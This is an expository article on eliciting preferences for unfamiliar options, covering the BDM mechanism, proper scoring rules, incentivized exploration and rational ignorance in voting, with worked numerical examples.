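# Incentives to learn about unfamiliar options before choosing, in market research and collective decisions

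## Stating a preference about something one does not yet know

Preference elicitation is the part of economics that studies how to find out what people want and how much they want it. Firms use its methods to forecast sales, and charities and governments use them to set prices and subsidies. Designers of elections face a related task when they turn votes into a decision. Most standard methods assume that people already know their preferences and need only a reason to report them honestly. That assumption is doubtful for anything new, because working out what an unfamiliar product or policy is worth takes time and effort, and the usual methods give people little incentive to do it.

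A company may ask a shopper what she would pay each month for a meal-kit subscription that it has not yet launched. After seeing a photograph and a short description, she may name a figure in good faith, but a few weeks of cooking with the kits would probably change it. Similarly, a citizen can vote on a ballot measure about how her city should finance its waterworks without having read it. She would be voting on a hunch, and an evening spent reading the measure and the budget might have reversed her vote.

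In both cases, the person who designs the question and wants to use the answer is called the planner, and the person who answers is the participant. The participant's value is what the option is worth to her in money once she has learned about it, and her learning cost is the time, effort or money she spends to find out. Before learning, she has only a guess at her value.

### Why the guess is not enough

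Suppose the shopper thinks the meal kits are equally likely to be worth $90 or $10 a month to her, depending on how often she would cook, so her best guess is the average, $50. If 1,000 shoppers are in her position and the company charges $40, all 1,000 subscribe. After a few months, about 500 learn that the kits are worth only $10 a month to them and cancel. The shoppers' initial guesses predict how many subscribe at launch, but predicting how many stay requires knowing what the kits are actually worth to them.

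Whether a planner needs people's initial guesses or their informed values depends on the decision. A company planning a launch-week promotion can work with guesses, but an investor or a company deciding how large a warehouse to build needs the informed values. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025), the main theoretical treatment of the problem, makes the same point about long-term demand, since people who don't know a product at launch tend to become familiar with it later, through their own use or through early adopters and critics. Informed values also matter for a ballot measure, because citizens live under the policy after the vote, whatever they knew when they voted.

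People may state a preference for a product long before they can judge its value, as a study of water filters in northern Ghana shows. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and utilizing willingness-to-pay*, offered a clay filter to 1,265 women who looked after children, in 15 villages where no one had seen it before. A charity demonstrated the filter and installed one at the village health worker's home, and families had two weeks to taste the water and ask questions before anyone named a price. The median household would pay only 10 to 15 percent of what the filter cost to make. A month later, children's diarrhea had fallen by about a third in households with the filter. After a year, surveyors found only 40 to 50 percent of the filters undamaged and in use, and the households that had offered least were the most likely to have stopped using theirs. The early offers therefore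 gave some indication of later use, but much of the benefit depended on continued upkeep, which a family could hardly judge from a visit to the health worker's home.

### Mechanisms, incentives and equilibria

Economists call the rules of a survey, auction or vote a mechanism. The planner announces in advance which answers participants may give and how those answers determine who receives what, who pays whom, and what the planner estimates or decides. A mechanism is incentive compatible if a participant does best by reporting honestly. This property concerns what she already believes, so a mechanism can reward her for honestly reporting a guess without giving her a reason to improve it.

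How much a participant learns, and what she then reports, may depend on what she expects the others to do. An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which nobody gains by changing her own learning or reporting, or both, while everyone else's stays the same. A mechanism may have several equilibria. Suppose a planner pays people for forecasting one another's reports. It can be stable for everyone to study the product, since the reports then vary with its quality and studying it helps to forecast them. It can also be stable for nobody to study it, since uninformed reports are easy to predict. The favorable equilibrium is the one that serves the planner best, but real participants may not settle on it, so theorists like guarantees that hold in every equilibrium.

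Such forecasts are possible because values often move together. In the meal-kit example, whether a shopper's value was $90 or $10 depended on that shopper's own habits, so the errors went both ways and the average guess of $50 matched the average value. If the values instead depend on whether the ingredients arrive fresh, which nobody outside the company knows yet, all 1,000 shoppers still guess $50. But they are all wrong by $40 in the same direction, and interviewing another thousand would not help. Theorists use the term "the state" for a hidden fact that shifts many participants' values at once.

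### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism

A shopper who is asked what she would pay has a reason to answer low if she suspects that her answer will influence the price, as Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2012) note in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, an earlier version of the Ghana study. An offer at a fixed price removes this incentive but reveals little about the most a buyer would pay, because someone who buys at $2 might have been willing to pay $2.01 or $20.

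The usual remedy is the BDM mechanism, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). The participant states the highest price she would pay, and the planner then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated one, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing. Her statement therefore affects whether she buys but not the price she pays.

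Suppose a shopper knows a blender is worth $60 to her because she has just worn out one of the same model, and every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely.

- If she states $60, she buys in 60 cases out of 100, at an average price of $30. Her average gain is 0.6 × $30 = $18.
- If she states $80, the outcome changes only when the draw falls between $60 and $80, one time in five. She then pays $70 on average for a blender worth $60, which lowers her average gain by $2, to $16.
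- If she states $40, she misses the draws between $40 and $60, again one in five, on which she would have gained $10 on average. She too ends with $16.

The same reasoning works for any value and any spread of prices. Overstating her value adds only purchases she would regret, and understating it removes only purchases she would have welcomed. She therefore does best by stating her true value, though small errors lose her very little. With prices spread evenly over $100, misstating her value by *d* dollars costs her *d*²/200 dollars on average, so an error of $20 costs $2 and an error of $5 costs about 12 cents.

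The drawn price must stay secret until the bidder has committed to her bid. Berry and colleagues retell an early failure to keep it secret. In 1797 the poet Goethe invited the publisher Friedrich Vieweg to bid for a new poem against a price in a sealed envelope, but Goethe's lawyer told Vieweg the price. In Ghana, the field staff rehearsed the procedure with a bar of soap. They also asked each woman whether she would want to buy at slightly more than her bid, and let her raise it until she no longer wanted to. Of the 272 women who drew a price at or below their bid, 269 went through with the purchase.

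The proof that honesty is best also assumes that people follow expected-utility theory, weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability. For people who don't, such as those who would feel disappointed at losing a draw, the best statement can differ from the true maximum. The proof also assumes that the participant already knows her maximum is $60. In *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023) find that when a participant has yet to work out her maximum, the range of possible prices changes how much effort she puts into doing so.

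### Proper scoring rules

A second approach is to pay people for forecasts using a scoring rule, a formula that sets a forecaster's reward based on the probability she stated and the event that then occurred. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the forecast she believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives her a lower expected score.

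The oldest well-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950. In one simple version the planner pays $100 minus 100 times the squared error, where the error is the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70 percent chance and reports 0.7 receives $91 if it rains and $51 if it stays dry, so she expects

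0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51 = $79.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she receives $99 or $19, an average of $75. If she hedges and reports 0.5, she also receives $75. More generally, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* loses an average of 100(*p* − *q*)² dollars, which is zero only when *p* = *q*.

The planner could instead pay $100 times the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, but this more obvious formula would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 would earn 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = $58 on average by reporting it honestly, and $70 by claiming that rain is certain. Gneiting and Raftery show that the corresponding rule for continuous quantities, though intuitively appealing, has the same flaw.

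The quadratic rule rewards learning as well as honesty, and the reward for learning matters more for unfamiliar options. A forecaster with no idea whether it will rain reports 0.5 and earns $75. She would earn $100 if she could find out for certain, so the information is worth $25 to her. Multiplying all the payments by ten would make it worth $250, so a planner can choose how much a scoring rule pays for learning. The continuous ranked probability score extends the approach to forecasts of a quantity, such as an average price, by adding up the quadratic penalty over every threshold that the quantity might exceed. Forecasting sites also use proper rules to rate their users, with Good Judgement Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

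A planner can score a forecast only if he can observe the outcome, as he can with rain. He cannot observe how much a participant values a meal kit, so he cannot directly score her judgment of it. He can, however, pay her to forecast what the other participants will report.

### A model of costly learning

Camara and colleagues set out the planner's problem in a form general enough to prove what any mechanism could achieve. The planner recruits participants at random from a large population. Each has a value for the product, and a hidden state shapes how values are distributed across the population. Participants begin without knowing their values, and each can acquire signals, meaning pieces of information that come at a cost. Some signals concern her own value, others the state, and others a mixture. Once the planner has announced the mechanism, each participant chooses what to learn, sees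 the result, and sends her report. Her payoff is

*u* = *v x* + *t* − *c*,

where *v* is her value, *x* is 1 if she receives the product and 0 if she does not, *t* is any payment to her (negative if she pays), and *c* is her learning cost.

The planner in this model does not know how values are distributed or correlated, what signals exist, or what most of them cost. The participants know all of this, and they share the same initial beliefs about the state. A mechanism has to work for every arrangement that the assumptions allow. Camara and colleagues require this because it is often easy to design rules that suit one known arrangement, but those rules tend to fail when the details change.

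The planner can be sure only that each participant has access, at some finite cost, to a revealing signal, which tells her exactly what her own value is. The running example is a chatbot that its maker has yet to release. A week of testing might show a consumer fairly well what it would be worth to her, but not what it would be worth to anyone else. The model also assumes that acquiring one signal never prevents a participant from acquiring another.

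These assumptions are weaker than the usual one, that people know their values from the start, but they still exclude many cases. Camara and colleagues point out that each participant must be the authority on her own value, meaning that nobody else has information about it that she could not obtain. A patient judging a new drug may not meet that condition if her doctor can read test results that she cannot. A buyer may not meet it either if her satisfaction depends on how the product wears over ten years, which she cannot learn by study before the launch.

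In the model, the planner may pay any sum to any participant and recruit as many as he likes, and the results describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. A planner with a limited budget therefore cannot learn anything that this planner cannot. But a mechanism that works in the model might still be far too expensive for a real survey.

### Two benchmarks

Since perfect knowledge may be out of reach, Camara and colleagues compare mechanisms with two benchmarks. The ex-ante benchmark is the best the planner could do if he knew the participants' shared initial beliefs and nobody learned anything. The ex-post benchmark is the best he could do if every participant knew her value and reported it truthfully, and the sample were large enough to reveal the state.

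In the meal-kit example, suppose the ingredients are equally likely to arrive fresh or stale. If they are fresh, half the population values the subscription at $60 and half at $80. If they are stale, half values it at $20 and half at $40. The company wants to estimate the value of a customer it has not interviewed, and its loss is the square of its error. Under its initial beliefs, its best estimate is $50, and its expected loss is 500 because it is off by $10 half the time and by $30 the other half. This is the ex-ante benchmark. Once it knows whether the food is fresh, it estimates $70 or $30 and is always off by $10, so the ex-post benchmark is 100. The company cannot remove this remaining loss because customers differ and it has not interviewed this one.

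For a vote, the planner's loss falls as the population's gain from the chosen option rises. The ex-ante benchmark is the result of picking whichever option looks better under the initial beliefs, without consulting anyone. The ex-post benchmark is the result of picking the option that is better on average, given the state.

A planner who knew the initial beliefs could meet the ex-ante benchmark without running a survey. But he sees only reports, which can mislead him when participants learn a little and learn it unevenly. Camara and colleagues prove that the BDM mechanism sometimes fails to meet even this benchmark. They require a good mechanism to meet the ex-ante benchmark in every equilibrium and the ex-post benchmark in a favorable one.

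### What theorems, experiments and surveys can establish

A theorem here has the advantage of covering every pattern of values and learning costs that fits its assumptions, far more than anyone could test, but it applies only to participants who reason as an equilibrium requires, which includes anticipating how much strangers will bother to learn. Camara and colleagues did not test their mechanisms on people. They name such trials as the first task for later work, and also list small samples, tight budgets and participants who start with different beliefs.

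Experiments show how people respond to the rules. In a laboratory, the experimenter can know the honest answer in advance by handing out cards worth a stated sum in cash and asking participants to price them. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed experimental tests of mechanisms that should, in theory, produce honest answers, and concluded that the most popular ways of paying people for their beliefs discourage truthful reports. A scoring rule that is proper in theory can therefore fail in practice. Participants have nothing to learn about a cash card, however. With a real product, the experimenter can vary the reward for study and see whether people study more, but checking their answers requires either teaching them thoroughly or coming back much later, as the researchers in Ghana did.

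Surveys reach far more people, and they can describe how much a population knows and how its opinions vary with knowledge. But informed people also differ from uninformed people in other ways. If well-informed voters favor a measure, the reason may be what they have read, or it may be their income or the interest in politics that led them to read it. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have recorded. Giving information to people at random solves that problem, and several studies have found that it changes how people vote. However, this method measures only the effect of the facts the researchers chose to supply, and a voter who learned everything that mattered to her might think something different.

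## Theory: what purchase offers and trial payments reward

The BDM mechanism gives a participant some reason to learn what a product is worth to her, because a buyer who knows this makes fewer purchases she regrets and misses fewer good ones.

### What the BDM mechanism pays for learning

Suppose the planner draws the price evenly from a range of width *R* that starts at a lowest price *L* and covers every value a participant could have. A participant who knows that her value is *v* buys whenever the price falls between *L* and *v*. This happens with probability (*v* − *L*)/*R*, and she then pays, on average, (*v* − *L*)/2 less than the product is worth to her. Her average gain is therefore

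(*v* − *L*)²/(2*R*).

A participant who has not learned her value does best to state her average guess, *m*. Whatever she buys is worth *m* to her on average, so her average gain is (*m* − *L*)²/(2*R*).

To see what learning is worth in advance, average the informed participant's gain over all the values she might turn out to have. The average of (*v* − *L*)² equals (*m* − *L*)² plus Var(*v*), the variance of her value, which is the average squared gap between *v* and *m*. Subtracting the uninformed participant's gain leaves

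gain from learning = Var(*v*)/(2*R*).

A participant who cares only about her average gain will learn her value if doing so costs less than this.

A shopper thinks a bread machine is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to her, depending on whether she would keep baking, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100. If she doesn't learn the machine's value before making her offer, she states $50, buys half the time at an average price of $25, and has an expected gain of 0.5 × 25 = $12.50. If she learns it first, she buys at any price when the machine is worth $100, for an average gain of $50, and never buys when it is worth nothing. Her expected gain is then $25, so learning is worth $12.50 to her. The formula gives the same result, since the variance is 2,500 and 2,500/200 = 12.5.

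Nobody facing these prices can gain more than that, because an even chance of the two extremes is the greatest uncertainty the range allows. In general, the reward for learning is at most one-eighth of the width of the price range, and usually much smaller. If the shopper thinks the machine is worth either $40 or $60, she gains only 50 cents by learning which.

Researchers often carry out only some of the choices that participants make, since selling the product to everyone would be expensive or impossible. The chance that they carry out a given choice is the realization probability. If it is 1 in 30, the $12.50 reward for learning shrinks to about 42 cents. The shopper then behaves as she would if the purchase were certain and learning cost 30 times as much. Widening the price range also weakens her motive to learn. With prices from $0 to $200, half the draws are above anything she would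 pay, so knowing her value wouldn't change her decision at those prices, and the reward halves from $12.50 to $6.25.

Neither change affects what she should report, which is the value she currently expects, as long as the realization probability is above zero and the range covers her value. A planner can therefore run a survey in which every answer is honest but almost nobody has thought about the product. A hypothetical question, with a realization probability of zero, gives her no financial reason to learn. A flat fee for taking part doesn't help either, because she receives it whatever she knows.

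An ordinary shop can give a customer a stronger motive to learn than the BDM mechanism does. If the bread machine costs $50, an uninformed shopper expects to gain nothing from buying it, while an informed one gains $50 half the time, so learning is worth $25. At a price of $10, learning only saves her from wasting $10 half the time, so it is worth $5. Under the BDM mechanism, the value of learning is an average over all such prices. A planner could double that value by offering a fixed price of $50, but he would have to guess that she is undecided at that price, and he would learn only whether her value lies above or below it.

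He also cannot simply raise the stakes, as he could with a scoring rule. Under the BDM mechanism the stake is the product itself, and ten bread machines are not worth ten times as much to a shopper as one.

### When free information makes the estimate worse

Weak incentives to learn would do limited harm if they left everyone with the same initial guess. All participants would report the same figure, and a planner who used the average report as his estimate would meet the ex-ante benchmark, the best he could do if nobody learned anything. But people usually learn something, and it tends to be whatever is easiest to learn. Camara and colleagues prove that the BDM mechanism can then leave the planner worse off than this benchmark.

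Their proof rests on one example, in which every value is either 0 or 1. A version with a product and dollar amounts might run as follows. A company plans to sell a zoom lens that clips onto a phone. The lens is worth $100 to someone whose phone it fits and nothing to anyone else, and everybody knows that it fits half of all phones. The company's website has a free compatibility checker, which is equally likely to work or to be faulty. A working checker shows a green light if the lens fits and a red light if it doesn't. A faulty one always shows a green light. Participants aren't told which kind they are using, but it is the same for all of them, so whether the checker works is the state. A participant could also pay a technician to find out for certain whether the lens fits her phone, but he charges more than $100.

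The example then unfolds in four steps.

1. Half of all phones fit whether or not the checker works, so the average value is always $50. The planner's best estimate is also $50, and he would make it if he knew only the participants' initial beliefs.
2. Everyone uses the checker, because it is free. Nobody pays the technician, who charges more than the lens could be worth.
3. A participant who sees a red light knows that the lens is worthless to her and reports $0. One who sees a green light has to consider four equally likely cases, since the checker may work or not and the lens may fit or not. The light is green in three of them, and the lens fits in two of those three. She therefore reports two-thirds of $100, or $66.67.
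4. If the checker is faulty, every participant reports $66.67, and so does the average. If it works, about half report $66.67 and half report $0, for an average of about $33.33.

The planner's estimate is thus always about $16.67 too high or too low, although the correct answer never changes. Let his loss be the squared error in predicting the value of a customer he has not interviewed. That value is always $50 away from the best estimate, so the ex-ante benchmark is a loss of 2,500. Under the BDM mechanism, the loss rises to about 2,778.

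Each participant is nonetheless better informed than before. Without the checker, everyone would report $50 and be wrong by $50, a squared error of 2,500. With it, the average squared error of an individual report falls to about 1,667. The estimate gets worse because individual errors no longer cancel out, as they do exactly when everyone reports $50. With a faulty checker, people whose phones don't fit overstate their value by $66.67 and the others understate theirs by only $33.33, so the average is too high. With a working checker, people whose phones don't fit report correctly, but the others still understate by $33.33 because they can't be sure the checker works, so the average is too low.

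A larger sample would not remove the error, because everyone uses the same checker. If each participant had her own checker, and the checkers' faults were independent, three-quarters of participants would see a green light and report $66.67. The average report would be the correct value, $50.

Better coordination among participants would not help, because under the BDM mechanism a participant's best report does not depend on what others do. Camara and colleagues therefore conclude that the mechanism can miss the ex-ante benchmark even in favorable equilibria. The technician's fee does not have to be extreme for this to happen. A participant who has seen a green light still faces a variance of about 2,222, so with prices from $0 to $100 she would pay at most $11.11 to resolve the uncertainty. If the realization probability were 1 in 30, she would pay at most 37 cents.

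One constructed example proves that this failure can happen, but not that it happens often. The failure requires an easily consulted source of information that many participants share and whose reliability they cannot judge. For a new product, advertising and reviews by well-known critics could be such sources, since they reach many people at once. Camara and colleagues propose paying participants to predict the average report, which gives them a reason to learn until their errors are no longer correlated.

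### Steering people toward the unfamiliar option

A planner who knows that people avoid an unfamiliar option might try the more direct approach of getting them to choose it. Economists and computer scientists call this incentivized exploration. Exploring means choosing an option partly for the information it yields, rather than exploiting, which means choosing whatever already looks best.

*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) sets out the basic model. People arrive one at a time, and each chooses one option and receives its reward. The planner sees each choice and its reward, but learns nothing about the options that person passed over. The planner wants the whole population to do well over time, but each person wants only the best reward for herself, and the benefit of trying something new goes mostly to people who come later.

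*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) has an example of how little people may learn about an unfamiliar option, which can be pictured as a choice between two restaurants. Restaurant A gives every diner the same reward, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5. Restaurant B also gives every diner the same reward, but it is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5. On average A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, so the first diner goes to A. If her experience becomes public, the second diner tries B only if A's reward was below 0, which has a one in six chance. Otherwise everyone goes to A forever, even though B may be better.

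The planner can do better by keeping the first diner's experience secret and only making recommendations. Suppose he sends the second diner to B whenever A's reward was 1 or less. She knows this rule, so when sent to B she infers that A's reward is between −1 and 1, and 0 on average. She expects the same from B, so she has no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that someone tries B, to one in three.

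If the second diner did not try B, the planner can get the third to try it. He recommends B to her if the second diner tried B and found it better than A, or if nobody has tried B and A's reward was somewhat above 1. She would like to follow the recommendation only in the first case, but she cannot tell which case she is in. As long as the planner doesn't use her to explore too often, following his advice is worthwhile on average. He can treat later diners in the same way, raising the limit on A's reward each time.

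Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy has this form. They also show that the number of people who have to explore does not grow with the population. Everyone after these explorers gets the better option, so the average loss per person, compared with a planner who could give orders, shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

The policy works only if A might turn out worse than B's average. If A were certain to be worth more than 0, diners could never take a recommendation of B as a sign that A was worse, and they would all ignore the planner. The policy also requires that diners not see one another's choices. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, show that it fails even if each person sees only what the person just before her chose. A third diner who knows that the second went to A can infer that a recommendation of B makes her the first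 to try it. They construct a different scheme that still works when few people can observe many others.

Later authors weaken other assumptions. Most early models assume that everyone, including the planner, starts with the same beliefs. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, prove that following recommendations can be close to each person's best choice even when people's beliefs conflict and the planner knows none of them. Their result requires each person to be unsure of her place in the sequence, but it is enough that someone who knows she is roughly the 113,000th customer is uncertain by about 500 places either way. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, show people a selection of earlier choices and rewards instead of a recommendation, so that people can reason less carefully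 about the planner's motives.

### Paying people to try it

The planner can also pay people to choose particular options. *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies such payments when everyone can see all past results. For example, an online shop might discount a camera that has few reviews so that later customers can learn whether it is good. The smallest payment that works is the difference between the value a person expects from her favorite option and the value she expects from the one the planner wants her to try. If restaurant A turned out to be worth 3 and B is worth 0 on average, the planner must pay 3 for one visit to B.

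How much this costs over time depends on how patient the planner is. Let γ be the weight he gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and let OPT be the total discounted reward he could achieve by making every choice himself. Frazier and colleagues ask whether he can guarantee a fraction ρ of OPT with total discounted payments of at most a fraction *b* of OPT, whatever the options happen to be. They show that he can if

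√*b* + √(1 − ρ) > √γ,

and that this condition is essentially exact. With γ = 0.9, a planner who pays nothing can be sure of only about 10 percent of OPT. If he spends 9 percent of OPT, he can be sure of about 58 percent, and if he spends 25 percent, of nearly 80 percent. A fairly small budget therefore does much of the work. To reach these guarantees, the planner lets some randomly chosen customers decide freely and pays the others to choose the option that is better in the long run.

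According to Kremer and colleagues, a planner who can use both secrecy and money should spend all the money on the second person, because her willingness to try B determines how much the planner can offer everyone after her. Payments can also speed up exploration where recommendations alone would take a very long time to get started, though *Geometry Meets Incentives* notes that regulation and ethics may rule them out in some applications.

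These payments reward a choice, so a planner must be able to see the choice to use them. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, give the example of a funding agency that sees a scientist's result but cannot tell whether it came from an ambitious plan or from luck. They show that payments based on results alone cannot lead people to the best options. They also allow for people who value money differently, such as a professional photographer who won't accept a worse camera for a discount that would satisfy an amateur.

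### When choosing an option teaches people its value

All of these models assume that people learn an option's worth by using it, and that the planner immediately observes the reward they receive. No one has to study the option, so a planner who can get people to choose it can also get them to learn about it.

The assumption fits repeated consumption with quick feedback. Kremer and colleagues discuss Waze, a navigation service whose users' phones report their speed and location as they drive. One of its founders acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. The driver finds out how long the road takes by driving it, and the phone reports this to Waze. Restaurants and hotels fit less well, because diners and guests have to write reviews, and those who do may not be typical. Tastes also differ, so one person's experience is only partial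 evidence for the next. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that when tastes differ, some kinds of people may never try certain options, whatever the planner recommends and however long he has.

A one-off survey about an unfamiliar product lacks most of these features. The participant can choose the product without learning anything about it, because she finds out its value only by spending time on it. The planner sees her answer but never the value, has no long sequence of later customers to help him correct a mistake, and is often asking about a product that does not exist yet.

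Paying people to choose the product in such a survey can weaken their motive to learn. Suppose the shopper can buy the bread machine for $50, which makes learning its value worth $25 to her. If the planner adds a $20 bonus for buying it, the machine effectively costs her $30. She would now buy it even without investigating, so learning only saves her from wasting $30 half the time and is worth $15. With a $50 bonus, the machine is free and she has no reason to learn at all. A bonus can also strengthen the motive to learn. At a price of $90, she would refuse the machine unless she knew that she wanted it, so learning is worth only $5. A $40 bonus raises that to $25 by lowering the effective price to $50, where she is undecided. Under the BDM mechanism, a bonus raises the price she states by the same amount, so her motive to learn stays the same as long as the price range still covers her answers.

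Models of consumer search come closer to the survey problem because they separate learning from choosing. In *Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning* by Immorlica, Mao and Tzamos (2019), a person can learn what each option is worth to her, at a fixed cost, before choosing one, as a high school student may visit several colleges before enrolling. Later students hear how good the visited colleges were. If all students had the same tastes, they would stop looking once one of them found a good enough college, and everyone after them would go there. With moderate differences in taste, a college that earlier students loved will sometimes disappoint later ones, so students keep looking, and the average student does better than if tastes were identical. *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly* studies investors on crowdfunding platforms, who would rather rely on what earlier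 investors learned than pay to investigate themselves. The platform may do better by concealing some of that information at certain times, so that later investors still have a reason to investigate.

In both settings, the person who learns about the options also lives with her choice. The student will attend the college, and the investor's money is at risk. A survey participant whose choice counts one time in 30 has only a thirtieth of that stake.

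A trial can still work if the planner controls the whole process. He could pay people to use a meal kit for a month, check that they cook with it, and then run the BDM mechanism. The trial payment would give people experience with the kit, and the BDM mechanism would only have to elicit honest answers, which it does well. This requires a finished product and enough time, and it works best when a month of use is a good guide to later years. Policies rarely meet these conditions. A citizen cannot try out a way of financing her city's waterworks by herself, and if the city adopts it as an experiment, everyone has to pay for it.

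## Theory: what a vote rewards

A citizen cannot try out a way of financing the waterworks before voting on it, but she can read the measure. Majority rule gives her little reason to, because reading changes what she gets only if her vote is pivotal, meaning it decides the outcome, and in a large electorate it almost never is. Camara and colleagues identify two further problems. Majority rule does not reward a voter for the benefit her informed vote brings to everyone else, and it can lead a poorly informed voter to vote against the option she thinks is better.

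### The chance of being pivotal

With an even number of other voters, her vote decides the outcome only if theirs split exactly in half. Suppose there are 2*n* of them and each independently supports the measure with probability *s*. The chance of an even split is

(2*n*)!/(*n*! *n*!) × [*s*(1 − *s*)]ⁿ.

When *s* is one-half, this is close to 1/√(π*n*).

| Other voters | Each supports with probability 50% | Each supports with probability 55% |
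|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | below 1 in 10²³ |

Suppose a ballot measure would leave a voter either $200 better off or $200 worse off, and both seem equally likely until she reads it. If she is pivotal, meaning her vote decides the outcome, and she hasn't read the measure, she expects to gain nothing whichever way she votes. If she has read it, she approves it only when it is good for her, which is worth $100 on average. Reading is therefore worth $100 times her chance of being pivotal. That is about $8 if there are 100 other voters, each equally likely to vote either way, and about 80 cents if there are 10,000. If each of the 10,000 instead has a 55% chance of voting yes, reading is worth practically nothing. A low chance of being pivotal weakens a voter's motive to learn just as a low realization probability, the chance that a choice is carried out, weakens a shopper's.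 However, the planner cannot directly set the chance of being pivotal.

These figures assume that she knows how popular the measure is. If she thinks support could be anywhere from 45 to 55 percent, her chance of being pivotal among 10,000 others is about 0.1 percent, so reading is worth about 10 cents. That is far more than zero, but less than the value of a minute of most people's time.

### What one informed vote is worth to everyone else

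Now suppose the measure is good or bad for all citizens alike and the others vote by guessing. If one citizen among 10,001 reads it, each citizen's expected gain rises by 80 cents, or about $8,000 in total. She counts only her own 80 cents, so she won't read it if doing so takes a dollar's worth of her time. With 101 voters, her own gain would be $8 and the total about $800. Making the electorate a hundred times larger thus cuts her own gain to a tenth while raising the total gain tenfold.

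As more citizens read about the options, each additional reader adds less public benefit, but the gap between private and public benefit remains. The political economist Anthony Downs made this argument in 1957, and economists call the result rational ignorance.

Some citizens study a measure because they think they ought to. In *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, Feddersen and Sandroni (2006) model an electorate that includes such voters. They find that a significant share of the electorate spends time or money to learn, but some voters stay uninformed even when learning takes almost no time or money. Better information improves the outcome in their model, although the share of informed voters may fall.

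### Voting as if the vote were decisive

A partly informed voter also has to decide how to use what she knows. Her vote matters only when it is pivotal, so she should consider what would be true in that case.

Suppose three members of a water board must decide whether to replace a reservoir's liner. They all want the right decision, consider both mistakes equally bad, and initially think the liner is as likely to be leaking as sound. Each privately runs one test. A leaking liner fails the test nine times in ten, but a sound one also fails four times in ten.

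One member's test comes back as a failure. On that evidence alone, the chance of a leak is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent, so she favors replacement. If the other two vote according to their own tests, however, her vote counts only when one of their tests failed and the other passed. That happens 18 percent of the time with a leaking liner and 48 percent of the time with a sound one, because a leaking liner rarely passes. Taking this into account, the chance of a leak in the case where her vote matters is

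(0.18 × 0.9)/(0.18 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.4) = 46 percent.

She should therefore vote against replacement, even though she believes the liner is probably leaking. Austen-Smith and Banks showed more generally, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), that even when all voters want the same thing, it may not be an equilibrium for each to vote for the option she thinks better. The jury theorem holds that a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. Their result undermined the usual argument for the theorem, because earlier proofs had assumed honest voting.

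In the liner example, strategic voting does some good. If one member always votes against replacement and the other two follow their tests, the board decides correctly 82.5 percent of the time, up from 81 percent. Because the members share a goal, a better outcome for one is better for all. Strategic voting can do much more harm when a policy creates winners and losers.

### When support from others is a warning

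Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025), in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, begin with three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol, who choose between a reform and the status quo. The status quo gives everyone 0, while the reform gives two of them 2 each and the third −3. Each voter is equally likely to be the loser, so the reform's expected payoff is 1/3 for each, and all three would support it if they knew nothing more. It would also win if all three knew who the loser was, since the two winners would outvote her.

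Suppose that each voter has a small, independent chance λ of privately learning whether she would gain or lose from the reform. Informed voters vote for what is good for them. Ali and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which all uninformed voters reject the reform.

To see why, suppose Ann is uninformed and expects the others to behave this way. Her vote changes the outcome only if one of them, say Bella, votes for the reform and the other, Carol, votes against it.

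1. Only an informed winner votes for the reform, so Bella must be a winner. The one remaining winner is either Ann or Carol.
2. If Carol is the loser, she votes against the reform whether or not she knows it. If Carol is a winner, she votes against it only if she is uninformed, which has probability 1 − λ.
3. Ann's chance of being a winner is therefore 1/(2 − λ), which is close to one-half when λ is small. Before considering the other votes, she would have put it at two-thirds.
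4. At even odds the reform is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 to her, so she votes against it. The same holds for any λ below one-third.

With λ at 10 percent, the reform passes only if both winners are informed, which happens one time in a hundred. In 73 percent of cases nobody has learned anything, and all three vote against a policy that each expected to benefit from, simply because others might know more. If everyone's information were public, these voters would see that they were all uninformed and pass the reform.

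Ali and colleagues then allow for larger electorates and for uncertainty about the number of winners. Learning that others would benefit can now be good news for an uninformed voter, because it may mean that the policy has many winners, or bad news, because others may have already taken the winning places. If the second effect dominates, there is an equilibrium in which the worse policy wins almost surely. Otherwise, every equilibrium almost surely selects the better one. The risk that the worse policy wins grows as losers lose more relative to what winners gain. It disappears if voters can learn only totals, such as the number of winners, and not who the winners are.

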